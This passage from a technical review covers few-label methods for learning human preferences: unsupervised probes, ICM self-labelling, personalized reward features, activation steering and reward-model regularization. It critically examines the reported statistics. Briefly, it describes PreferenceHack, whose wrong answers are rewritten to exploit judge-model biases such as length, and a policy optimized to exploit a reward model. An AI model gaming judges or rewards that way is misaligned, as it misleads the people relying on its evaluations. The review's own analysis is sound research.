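Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble, which combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes in case one of the less prominent directions is the right one. The probes were either random directions or principal components. The second was to use easy labels, from the number comparisons, which could show which directions have to do with truth. One version combined both remedies by weighting each probe by how well it did on the easy task. A probe that ranks 90% of easy pairs correctly gets about 20 times the weight of one that ranks 60% correctly.

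Each remedy helped in some cases. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on the political statements, but they did not avoid toxicity on the news comments. Easy labels gave a good result on malicious commands with the larger model but a poor one with the smaller model. Neither remedy raised relative confidence to 60% on the mixture of maths and politics, and a weighted ensemble of principal components also lost some accuracy on the maths.

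That last failure is unsurprising, since every comparison of numbers has a correct answer. Labels from such a task can indicate where the model represents truth, but they include no questions that people answer differently because they want different things. Adding some contested questions to the easy set would be a natural next step.

### Letting the model label its own examples

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's output probabilities where CCS uses its hidden states. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives a labelled dataset the score

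α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The probability comes from a pretrained model that has the other labelled examples in its prompt. It is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model can recognise from the examples. But a dataset in which every label is "True" is also very predictable, so the score subtracts the number of contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α, between 20 and 50 in their experiments, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

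Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. ICM instead starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the most probable label according to the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score, and keeps one that lowers it with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. The model then trains on the finished labels.

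Wen and colleagues tested this on preferences using Alpaca, a set of user requests with two replies each. They used 2,048 training examples and checked the results against the majority vote of four people.

| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ICM, Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0% |
| One human label per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| CCS probe, best layer and sign | 53.0% |

They conclude that ICM beats crowdsourced labels. With 933 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it would be safer to say that ICM matched them. The CCS result of 53% is little better than chance. A useless probe would reach 53% at any one layer about 7% of the time, and the reported result is the best over many layers.

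In a larger test, Anthropic's researchers labelled 5,000 comparisons with a version of ICM, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model fitted to production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with another of the company's reward models. People did not compare the two assistants' replies.

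Labels from ICM worked better in a prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, even where they are wrong. If so, ICM's errors are systematic, and training on its labels reinforces the model's existing interpretation of "helpful and harmless". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes such methods as regularisation, with the pretrained model as the prior. A set of labels to which the model assigns high joint probability has a short description under that prior. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the prior matches the preferences one wants to learn.

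### A simpler method and a low bar

In 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM accounted for its performance. In their much simpler method, bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples without help, then uses them in the prompt to label the next batch, repeating this once or twice. With an added check for contradictions, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many examples with true labels. After fine-tuning, the figure was 91% to 99%. Canavan and colleagues describe bootstrapped labels as similar in accuracy to ICM's but requiring far less computation. ICM's computation grows with the square of the number of examples, and labelling 256 of them with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

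Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, though they used the published code and confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but finding the peak requires labels.

Their most telling result for preferences is that, on Alpaca, a prompt containing one example with a random label came within 1 point of a prompt full of examples with true labels. The example seems to show the model what kind of answer to give, while the preference comes from the model itself. Mallen and Belrose's experiments with examples in the prompt suggested the same. So matching true labels on Alpaca, with a prompt or about 2,000 training examples, is weak evidence that a method has learned anyone's preferences, because the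 people who labelled Alpaca wanted roughly what the pretrained model already represents as a good answer.

The methods without labels also stopped matching true labels when labels were plentiful. With about 30,000 training examples, fine-tuning on true labels gained about 10 points on Alpaca and on the maths problems. The methods without labels gained less, usually nothing, or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model something new, which its own labels cannot do. They did not test ICM with that many examples.

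### A preference the model cannot guess

Label-free methods can have an advantage over human labels when people are bad at the task. When Wen and colleagues asked annotators which of two blog posts a man had written, the annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time. But the correct answer to that question doesn't depend on what the annotators think. When the target is what people prefer, their judgement defines the correct answer, so a model can improve on their labels only where those labels are careless or mistaken by the people's own standards.

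Wen and colleagues also invented a preference that a model could not have learned. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". The prompt asked only which poem was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not favour mentions of the sun.

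A few labels would change that. Suppose the person always chooses the sun poem and each wrong explanation agrees with half of the person's choices. If the right explanation is among a million candidates, 25 labels are enough to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

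## Experiments on fitting one person's preferences from a few examples

Twenty-five labels are enough to learn that someone prefers poems that mention the sun only if "mentions the sun" is already on the list of candidate explanations. Other people's labels can supply such a list. When many people compare answers, their disagreements show which qualities people value differently. A new person's labels are then needed only to estimate how much that person values each quality.

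An ordinary reward model averages out disagreements between users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A model fitted to both users' labels gives the two answers about the same score, which helps neither user.

### Shared features and personal weights

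Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, keep the disagreements by giving each person their own weights. Their reward-feature model scores answer y to prompt x for person h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a short list of reward features, which a language model computes the same way for everyone, and w_h is the list of weights person h puts on them. In the first stage of training, the builder trains the language model and all the raters' weights together, using labels from many raters, each marked with an anonymous rater number. In the second stage, the builder freezes the features and fits only a new person's weights to that person's comparisons. This second stage is a linear probe with perhaps 32 inputs instead of thousands. Raters don't have to explain their choices, and nobody names the features in advance.

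Suppose the first stage has produced three features, which happen to track warmth, detail and humour. A new user, Ana, compares three pairs of answers and chooses one from each. For each pair, the table shows the chosen answer's score on each feature minus the other answer's score.

| Comparison | Warmth | Detail | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

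With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5, fitting the first comparison gives warmth and detail a weight of 0.52 each, because we can't tell from it which of them Ana liked. Adding the second raises the weight on warmth to 1.04 and lowers the weight on detail to 0. Adding the third gives humour a weight of −0.68. In a new pair, answer A is 2 units warmer, 3 units less detailed and 1 unit funnier than answer B. A's score is therefore higher than B's by 2 × 1.04 − 0.68 = 1.4, so the model predicts an 80% chance that Ana prefers A.

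If Ana had clicked the wrong answer in the second comparison, the fit would have given detail a weight of 1.04 and warmth a weight of 0. The gap would then be −3.8 and the prediction 2%, so with this few labels, one wrong click can reverse a confident prediction.

### How accuracy grows with a person's labels

Barreto and colleagues tested the design on UltraFeedback with simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its average sentence length or its share of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total score across these properties. The model had no access to the properties. It had to learn 32 features from the choices of 60 simulated raters and then adapt to 500 new users.

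| Labels from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single reward model for everyone scored 62.6% without any labels from the new user. Someone who gives five labels or fewer is therefore better off with the general model, at least with this way of fitting the weights. Pulling a new user's weights towards the average rater's might avoid scoring worse than the general model when there are few labels.

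With ten labels, the alternatives did no better than the general model. Refitting the general model's last layer for each user gave 62.9%, which suggests that the features learned from pooled labels couldn't express how users differ. Small nonlinear networks on a frozen base scored 52% to 55%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large models from 2024, performed at about chance with ten of the user's choices in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suspect that these models ignored the examples and used their default preferences instead. A probe on the untuned model's hidden states, fitted separately to each user, would have been a useful comparison.

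These users' preferences are unusually hard to guess, because few real people have strong preferences about adverbs. A more realistic test used public reward models as the users. The reward-feature model learned from all but one of them and then adapted to the last with 50 labels. In most cases it matched or beat the alternatives. But Barreto and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the benefit on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

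They also prove a bound that bears on how to collect the shared labels. With m raters who each give n labels, the gap between a predictor's average loss on the training data and its average loss in the whole population is, for large m, at most about

√(2 log(2/δ) × (A/n + B) / m), with probability at least 1 − δ.

A measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. Adding raters shrinks both terms, but collecting more labels from the same raters shrinks only A/n, so some error remains however many labels each rater gives. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person, though in practice each rater must give enough labels for the first stage to estimate that rater's weights.

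### Choosing the questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and focuses on choosing good questions for each new person. Its method, PReF, keeps a running estimate of the person's weights and next asks about the pair whose predicted gap is most uncertain. Ana's first comparison doesn't show how she weighs warmth against detail or how much she values humour, so the next pair should differ in one of those ways. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

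Adding features lets the model describe people in more detail but leaves more weights to estimate. With 40 labels per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features. The factor √(d/n) in the earlier error bound is 0.39 for d = 6 weights and n = 40 labels. A probe with 4,096 weights would need about 27,000 labels for the same value.

Another experiment tested PReF on people, using features trained on simulated users. Each of 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons. They then made 15 more, choosing between a standard GPT-4o answer and one selected for their estimated tastes. They preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in technical subjects at Harvard and MIT, so their tastes may have been more alike than the public's.

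The personal answer was also always a revision of the standard one, and people might prefer a revised answer whatever traits the revision aimed for. Comparing it with revisions towards randomly chosen traits would show how much of the 67% comes from tailoring the answer to the person.

### Four labels from each person

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) further requires each person's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1, so everyone's reward is a weighted average of the same few reward functions. The method learns these functions as a linear layer on the frozen hidden states of a trained reward model. The next table compares its accuracy on new people with that of a single linear reward function, trained on the same hidden states with everyone's labels.

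| Test | Labels per new person | One function for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 643 new people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new people, 2,000 shared labels | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 new people, 3,000 shared labels | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, 1,000 simulated people with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The PRISM result is remarkable because four labels per person raised accuracy by 10 points. It also counts against the worry that tuning erases the preferences recorded in PRISM, since the hidden states came from a heavily tuned model. But it fits poorly with the other evidence, since fifty labels per person brought smaller gains on Reddit summaries, and five labels were worse than none in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because people's tastes vary less in summaries than in conversation,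 or because restricting the weights prevents wildly inaccurate estimates for new people. The restriction can't be the whole explanation, though, because PAL, an earlier method that also describes each person as a blend of prototypes, reached 70.8% on the people it was trained on but only 59.0% on new ones. The four-label result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Better shared training can also replace some of the personalisation. On the summaries, adding 1,000 shared labels cut LoRe's lead over the general function from 6.2 points to 2.4.

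### Counting everybody's labels

"Ten labels" describes only what the newcomer contributes. Someone must first pay for the labels that train the features.

| Experiment | Source of the shared labels | Shared labels | Labels per new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model, UltraFeedback | 60 simulated raters | about 192,000 | 10 to 90 |
| PReF, seven writing traits | GPT-4o playing 84 users | 8,400 | 15 |
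| PReF, PRISM profiles | GPT-4o playing 1,500 users | about 110,000 | 5 to 20 |
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 people | about 2,500 | about 4 |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 people | 2,000 or 3,000 | 50 |

The first figure is larger than UltraFeedback's 60,829 training pairs because training went through the pairs about three times and drew a new rater for each pair each time. PReF's totals include the labels that Shenfeld and colleagues set aside for testing. LoRe's small totals leave out the labels used earlier to train its reward model, which belongs to a family trained on roughly 80,000 pairs.

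Collecting the 110,000 labels for the features from people would cost $143,000 to $170,000 at the crowdworker rates Banerjee and colleagues estimate. The labels work out to 11 per user if 10,000 people share the features, but 5,500 per user if only 20 do. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a separate reward model for one person needs over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. At that rate, training a separate model for each person would take fewer labels in total for groups of fewer than about 230 people.

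Simulated raters remove most of the expense, but the features then describe how people differ in a language model's simulation. Shenfeld and colleagues used simulation because their training method requires several people to judge the same pair, and the original PRISM data lack this overlap. They describe collecting a large dataset with such overlap as an important next step.

### Steering hidden states with examples

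Researchers can also use a few labels to change how a model judges, without fitting a score to its hidden states. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a three-step method for doing this.

1. The model reads each labelled example, and the method averages the output of every attention head at the last token. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens.)
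2. A search over 600 steps selects the heads whose averages most improve the model's judgements on labelled examples.
3. For a new answer, the method inserts the stored averages at those heads, asks whether the answer meets the criterion and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

The method leaves the model's weights fixed and doesn't put the examples in the prompt. The researchers tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the method chose the better answer 77.2% of the time using up to 130 examples per category. Asking the model directly gave 72.0%, putting eight examples in the prompt gave 74.6%, and LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples gave 73.6%.

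The method reached 76.1% on RewardBench with twelve examples, so most of the gain came from those twelve. The model may have learned a preference from them, or only how to answer the question. Steering with random labels, as in the Alpaca control, would help to separate these explanations. RewardBench also records general judgements of quality, so the result doesn't show that the method can learn one person's taste.

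The same researchers built a test called PreferenceHack, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote wrong answers to exploit known biases of judging models. Each bias has 80 training examples and 920 test pairs. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct answer.

| Change to the wrong answer | Asked directly | Eight examples in the prompt | Steered with 80 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made longer | 1.4% | 8.7% | 78.4% |
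| Put in a structured format | 41.6% | 47.4% | 68.3% |
| Given a positive tone | 88.7% | 87.3% | 96.7% |

The improvement on length is very large, but the test doesn't show whether the model learned to ignore length or to prefer shorter answers. The wrong answer was the lengthened one in both training and testing, so always choosing the shorter answer would score very well. Testing on pairs in which the correct answer is longer would show whether steering had simply reversed the bias. Steering also worked less reliably on a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which reached only 49.2% on length, about the same as guessing.

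### Similarities that match people's

How well a model generalises from a few labels depends on which cases it treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) predict in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* that a model will learn people's values better if its measure of similarity matches theirs. They derive this for Gaussian process regression, which estimates a new case's score from the scores of known cases and the similarities among all the cases.

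Take two known actions with scores y₁ and y₂ and a similarity of k to each other, and a new action with a similarity of c to both. If every action has a variance of 1, the estimate for the new action is

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k).

Suppose a person has scored two kinds of theft at −2 each and regards them as fairly similar (k = 0.6). The new action is a third kind of theft, which the person thinks closely resembles the other two. If the model's similarity between the new action and each of the others is also high (c = 0.8), the estimate is −2. If it is low (c = 0.2), the estimate is −0.5, and the model may try the action. Wynn and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the error grows steadily as the model's similarities diverge from the person's. Mistakes about how new actions resemble known ones harm the estimate more than mistakes about how the known ones resemble each other.

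Wynn and colleagues tested the prediction with a bandit task, in which a program repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. In simulations with made-up scores, programs with more accurate similarities learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions. The main experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated each one from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. The researchers took similarities from a range of language models, let the program learn from 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, and tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

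On the unseen actions, models with more human-like similarities scored higher on morality (a rank correlation of 0.63) and made fewer choices rated below 50 (−0.69). During learning, these models also scored higher on average, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they made slightly more choices rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that these extra choices were rated just below 50 and that the models made far fewer severely bad choices.

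When the program used people's own similarity judgements to learn morality, it made about 38 harmful choices in 1,000 rounds. In a control experiment, where it treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths, it made 594.

The study supports the idea that a suitable representation helps labels generalise, but it doesn't show that a few labels are enough. The program received 1,000 rewards for 25 actions, an average of 40 each. Collecting people's similarity judgements also took a lot of work, as 200 participants made 140 each, or 28,000 for 50 actions.

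Wynn and colleagues also averaged the similarity judgements of English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaged about 20 people's ratings to get each action's score. Human-like similarities did not reliably improve predictions of how difficult people rated unseen actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on the individual. They could also fail to help with the preferences of anyone who groups actions differently from the majority. For example, someone who sees file sharing as theft and someone who sees it as lending need different similarities, and a model that matches one of them will generalise badly from the other's labels.

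### Value leanings inherited from the base model

Pretrained models also differ in the values they favour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

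Across 54 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if it reflects values. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the top ten answers of both groups, so the difference is relative. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training.

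They then trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference labels. More labels narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 seemed necessary to overcome it. In the run they tracked most closely, with about 77,000 labels, the gap shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. A reward model built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 labels.

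A large gap also remained between two reward models trained on the largest set, which had more than 630,000 labels. Both were trained with the method from *Regularizing Hidden States*, which preserves a model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that preserving this ability may also preserve the leaning, but they did not test that explanation separately. They also relied mostly on one-word answers, which people rarely ask a reward model to compare.

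If a base model's values still show after training on tens of thousands of labels, they probably show much more after training on a few dozen. A probe or a list of personal weights can correct a leaning only where the person's comparisons reveal it, and 15 questions about tone or length provide little information about the person's views on freedom and love. A simple check is to fit predictors to the same labels using base models from two families, then ask the person about the pairs on which the predictors disagree. This would not detect a leaning that both families share.

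### A person outside the shared features

Shared features work for a new person only if they capture what that person cares about. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some volunteers preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. They derived the features from seven traits, including length, formality and humour, and suggest that for some people, none of these traits could be used to improve on the standard answer.

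Suppose Ana cares mostly about whether an answer names its sources, which no feature records. Her comparisons will still produce weights, because longer or more formal answers will sometimes happen to name sources too. More labels make those weights more precise but cannot add the missing feature. If the best possible weights explain half the variance in her true score gaps, the predictor can reach 75% accuracy at most. If they explain a tenth, the limit is 60%, and if they explain nothing, it is 50%. (These figures assume normally distributed gaps and a person who always chooses the answer she values more.)

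LoRe is also limited because it does not allow negative weights. If every shared reward function favours long answers, no weighted combination of them can favour short ones, even though length is among the features. Barreto and colleagues raise the same objection to PAL, which cannot represent a person whose ideal answer lies outside the range its prototypes span. Their own model allows negative weights, so it can reverse a feature's effect, though it cannot add new features. It performed fairly well when new users valued the 13 properties in different proportions from the raters, but every user in that test still cared about the same 13.

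It is hard to detect when the features don't fit a person's preferences. With 15 comparisons held out for testing, measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a predictor whose true accuracy is 60% can easily score 75%. Pooling results across many users gives a more precise average but hides the few people the features don't fit. Predicting those people's preferences requires either recruiting raters who share their taste and retraining the features, or collecting several hundred comparisons from each person and fitting a separate model.

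## Tests on new kinds of prompts and answers

Five hundred comparisons can cover only a few topics and styles, so someone with few labels will mostly use the predictor on prompts and answers unlike the labelled ones. The experiments in this section fit a predictor on one kind of text and test it on another. Most used thousands of labels, so they are better evidence about which ways of constructing a predictor transfer than about how few labels are enough.

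### Moving a probe from one task to another

Maiya and colleagues fitted probes to tuned models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral). Of their six main datasets, NEWSROOM and SummEval contain people's ratings of news summaries, and HANNA contains ratings of short stories. The other three test common sense. The task is to choose the statement that fits a story in ROCStories, the more sensible answer to a question about a passage in MCTACO, and the earlier of two events in CaTeRS.

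Maiya and colleagues show the model both items and ask, for example, which is more coherent. One copy of the prompt ends by stating that the more coherent item is Choice 1, and the other copy ends with Choice 2. They compute centred differences between the last layer's hidden states at that final number, as in the contrast-pair methods above. They fit the labelled probes to these differences by logistic regression and use the first principal component as the unsupervised probe.

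Unsupervised probes agreed with people more often than the models' own answers did in every case except the smallest Qwen model. Probes trained on 5,000 labels did better still, and on the three Gemma 2 models they also beat LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same examples. For the ratings of summaries and stories, the fine-tuned models did worse than even the unsupervised probes. Maiya and colleagues suggest that ratings of qualities such as empathy are subjective, so fine-tuning would need many more labels to match them. But the fine-tuned models went through the examples only once, and more training might have narrowed the gap.

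They then tested the probes for Llama 3.1 70B from each dataset on the other five. The table shows the average of those five F1 scores. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and should be close to accuracy in a balanced choice between two options.

| Probe fitted on | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SummEval | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| HANNA | 0.69 | 0.85 |
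| ROCStories | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MCTACO | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CaTeRS | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The unsupervised probe scored higher than the labelled probe in 22 of the 30 individual transfers, tied in 3, and scored 0.01 lower in each of the other 5. In the transfer from SummEval to ROCStories, it scored 0.99 and the labelled probe scored 0.78.

Maiya and colleagues explain this by proposing that the contrast pairs make a general direction for judgement prominent, while labels let a probe use task-specific information that pulls it away from that direction. The angles between probes fit this explanation. Most unsupervised probes from different datasets pointed in similar or roughly opposite directions, with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7, while the similarities between probes trained with labels clustered around zero.

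Noise could produce the same pattern. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B have 8,192 entries, so a probe trained on 5,000 labels has more weights than labels and can fit every label, including the mistaken ones. Two probes that are mostly noise would also be nearly perpendicular. Fitting two labelled probes to separate halves of one dataset would help distinguish the explanations, because a real pull towards the task should affect both probes similarly.

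Under either explanation, labels should hurt transfer most where they disagree with the general direction, and the results in the table match this. On ROCStories and MCTACO, the unsupervised probes scored about 0.99 and 0.95, so the labels mostly agreed with what the model already represented, and adding them did not make transfer worse. On the other four datasets, the unsupervised probes scored between 0.70 and 0.78, and adding labels did make transfer worse. This is a problem for anyone who collects labels because a group's preferences differ from the model's, since the probe is supposed to learn those differences.

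### How the unsupervised probes got their sign

Unsupervised probes need outside information to set their sign. Maiya and colleagues report that the probes match "up to a sign flip", but they don't explain how they set the signs for scoring. The signs must not have been random, because about half the unsupervised scores in the transfer test would then have been below 0.5, and none is below 0.70.

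If the signs came from the dataset on which each probe was fitted, the comparison is fair, and a few labels are enough to determine the sign of a probe this accurate. The model's own answers could also have supplied the signs without any labels. But if the signs came from the target dataset, the unsupervised probes used information that the labelled probes did not have. This advantage cannot explain all the large gaps in the table, because a labelled probe that scores 0.78 already has the right sign.

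The unsupervised probes also scored almost the same on a given target whichever source they were trained on, scoring 0.77 on NEWSROOM from all five sources and 0.95 on MCTACO. They seem to detect a single judgement that the model has already made about whatever the prompt asks. Maiya and colleagues similarly suggest that the probes may detect the model's belief in the statement it has just read. Removing the probe's direction from every layer changed the models' own judgements on MT-Bench by at most 0.03, so the models don't appear to depend on that direction. Such a probe transfers well because what it detects changes with the prompt, but it cannot represent a preference that the prompt does not describe and the model would not infer.

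### Adversarial wording and other benchmarks

Maiya and colleagues also fitted probes on LLMBar's two ordinary subsets and tested them on its adversarial ones, where the worse answer looks better. With Llama 3.1 70B, both kinds of probe lost accuracy, but on all but one subset they lost much less than the model did when asked directly. Results were broadly similar for four smaller models, and the probes' advantage was clearest in the smallest, Gemma 2 2B.

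Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a narrow shift, in which the question and the benchmark stay the same. They compared probes with a judge's verdicts on eight benchmarks, fitting and testing each probe within one benchmark. Their basic probe beat the judge's verdict, averaged over both answer orders, by 30 points on the adversarial part of LLMBar and by 16 on RewardBench 2. On the other six benchmarks it led by at most 5 points, and on one of them, HH-RLHF, it trailed by 2. The probe's advantage over a single verdict was largest where answer length alone predicted the label well (a rank correlation of 0.90).

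As noted above, a length shortcut learned on one benchmark can mislead a probe on another. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested probes on eight benchmarks outside the probes' training data, and the probes beat the judge's verdict on only one. This result is compatible with the one on LLMBar, since a probe can resist misleading answers within one benchmark and still lose its advantage on another.

Two other recent studies fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on another, though neither predicted preferences. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), probes on judge models were transferred between GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems. Their scores on the ranking measure used above for the quirky models fell by between 0.04 and 0.27. In five of six cases, the judge's own probability of answering "yes", which requires no fitting, did better than the transferred probe. The models' numerical precision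 and the permitted length of replies changed along with the dataset, so the drop can't be attributed to the new problems alone.

The other study, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), had a better result. It used probes to predict whether a judge would change its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Probes fitted on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, worked on MT-Bench without any adjustment and scored between 0.69 and 0.85 for four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The labels describe the model's own behaviour rather than people's preferences, and that behaviour might take much the same form in every dataset. They also need no annotators, because they come from running the judge twice.

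### Keeping the hidden states usable for writing

Fine-tuning from a random reward head can distort the pretrained features, as the theory above explains. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this without freezing the model. They keep the original language head, which turns hidden states into predictions of the next token, and add a reward head that reads the same states. Training then minimises

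(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss.

The reward loss is the Bradley-Terry loss defined earlier. In the version that worked best, the text loss for each pair is

−log sigmoid(β × log P(preferred answer | prompt)),

where the language head supplies the probability P. The loss is low if the hidden states still allow the model to write the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and α to 0.01.

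Even at a weight of 0.01, the text loss matters because long answers have tiny probabilities. If log P is −200, the text loss is about 20 and adds 0.2 to the total, while the reward loss for a pair with equal scores is 0.69. A weight of 0.1 would make the text loss dominate, and accuracy on shifted tests fell when that weight was tried.

They motivate the text loss by imagining a policy optimized to exploit the reward model during training. This policy has an exact formula, and substituting it into the objective produces text losses like the one above. The actual method uses a separate language head in place of that policy, so the derivation suggests the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

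The main test used Gemma 2B Instruct and labels from Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of preference datasets. The new kinds of prompts and answers came from MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each table cell gives accuracy with 40,000 labels and then with 400,000.

| Predictor | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
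| Frozen model, trained head | 63.9%, 63.8% | 68.6%, 66.4% | 68.2%, 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 68.8%, 72.1% | 70.3%, 73.4% | 69.1%, 71.2% |
| Average of three fine-tuned models | 69.9%, 72.8% | 72.2%, 76.8% | 71.1%, 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the text loss | 71.5%, 73.2% | 78.7%, 79.8% | 73.0%, 73.4% |

On both shifted tests, the model trained with the text loss did better with 40,000 labels than the ordinary reward model did with 400,000, so adding the text loss helped more than having ten times as many labels. On familiar data, the model with the text loss was only 0.6 points behind. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so each score on it has a standard error of about 3 points, but the 8.4-point gap at 40,000 labels is probably real.

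A larger model, Mistral 7B Instruct, showed the same pattern on RewardBench. Cutting the labels from 400,000 to 40,000 lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.2%. The accuracy of the model with the text loss and a linear reward head fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%.

The text loss may help for reasons beyond preserving the hidden states. Yang and colleagues also tried it on ordinary web pages, books and papers instead of preferred answers. This worked about as well with 400,000 examples, but with 40,000 it scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 78.7% for preferred answers. Training the model to write the preferred answers uses the preference labels a second time, which could explain some of the advantage when there are fewer labels.

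### Why the frozen head stopped improving

Yang and colleagues conclude from the frozen head's low scores that pretrained features alone are not enough for learning preferences. On familiar data, the head scored 62.2% with 8,000 labels, 63.9% with 40,000 and 63.8% with 400,000, so the last 360,000 labels did not improve its score. Because the head was nonlinear, the limits of a linear probe cannot explain this plateau. Either the frozen states lacked some of the information that people's preferences depended on, or they held it in a form that the head could not learn to use.

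Kirin's linear probe reached 61.5% accuracy on HH-RLHF, which may be a second sign of such a ceiling. But Kirin did not vary the number of labels, and inconsistent labels also limit accuracy on HH-RLHF.

A frozen predictor that improves quickly and then stops improving can beat fine-tuning at 500 labels and lose at 40,000. The fine-tuned model gained 2.7 points when its labels rose from 8,000 to 40,000, or 3.9 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, it would score 62.2% with about 800 labels, matching the frozen head's score with 8,000. The frozen head would also do worse with 800 labels, so their scores would be equal at a smaller number, perhaps a few hundred. This extrapolation is rough, but it fits the mixed result at 500 labels, where the probe and the LoRA classifier each had one clear win.

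It doesn't explain why probes beat fine-tuning at 5,000 labels in Maiya and colleagues' experiment. The studies differ in several other ways.

| Study | Labels | Text behind each frozen hidden state | Fine-tuned rival | Better on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 | One answer | LoRA classifier | One clear win each |
| Maiya and colleagues | 5,000 | Both answers, a question and a verdict | Model trained to name the better answer | Probe |
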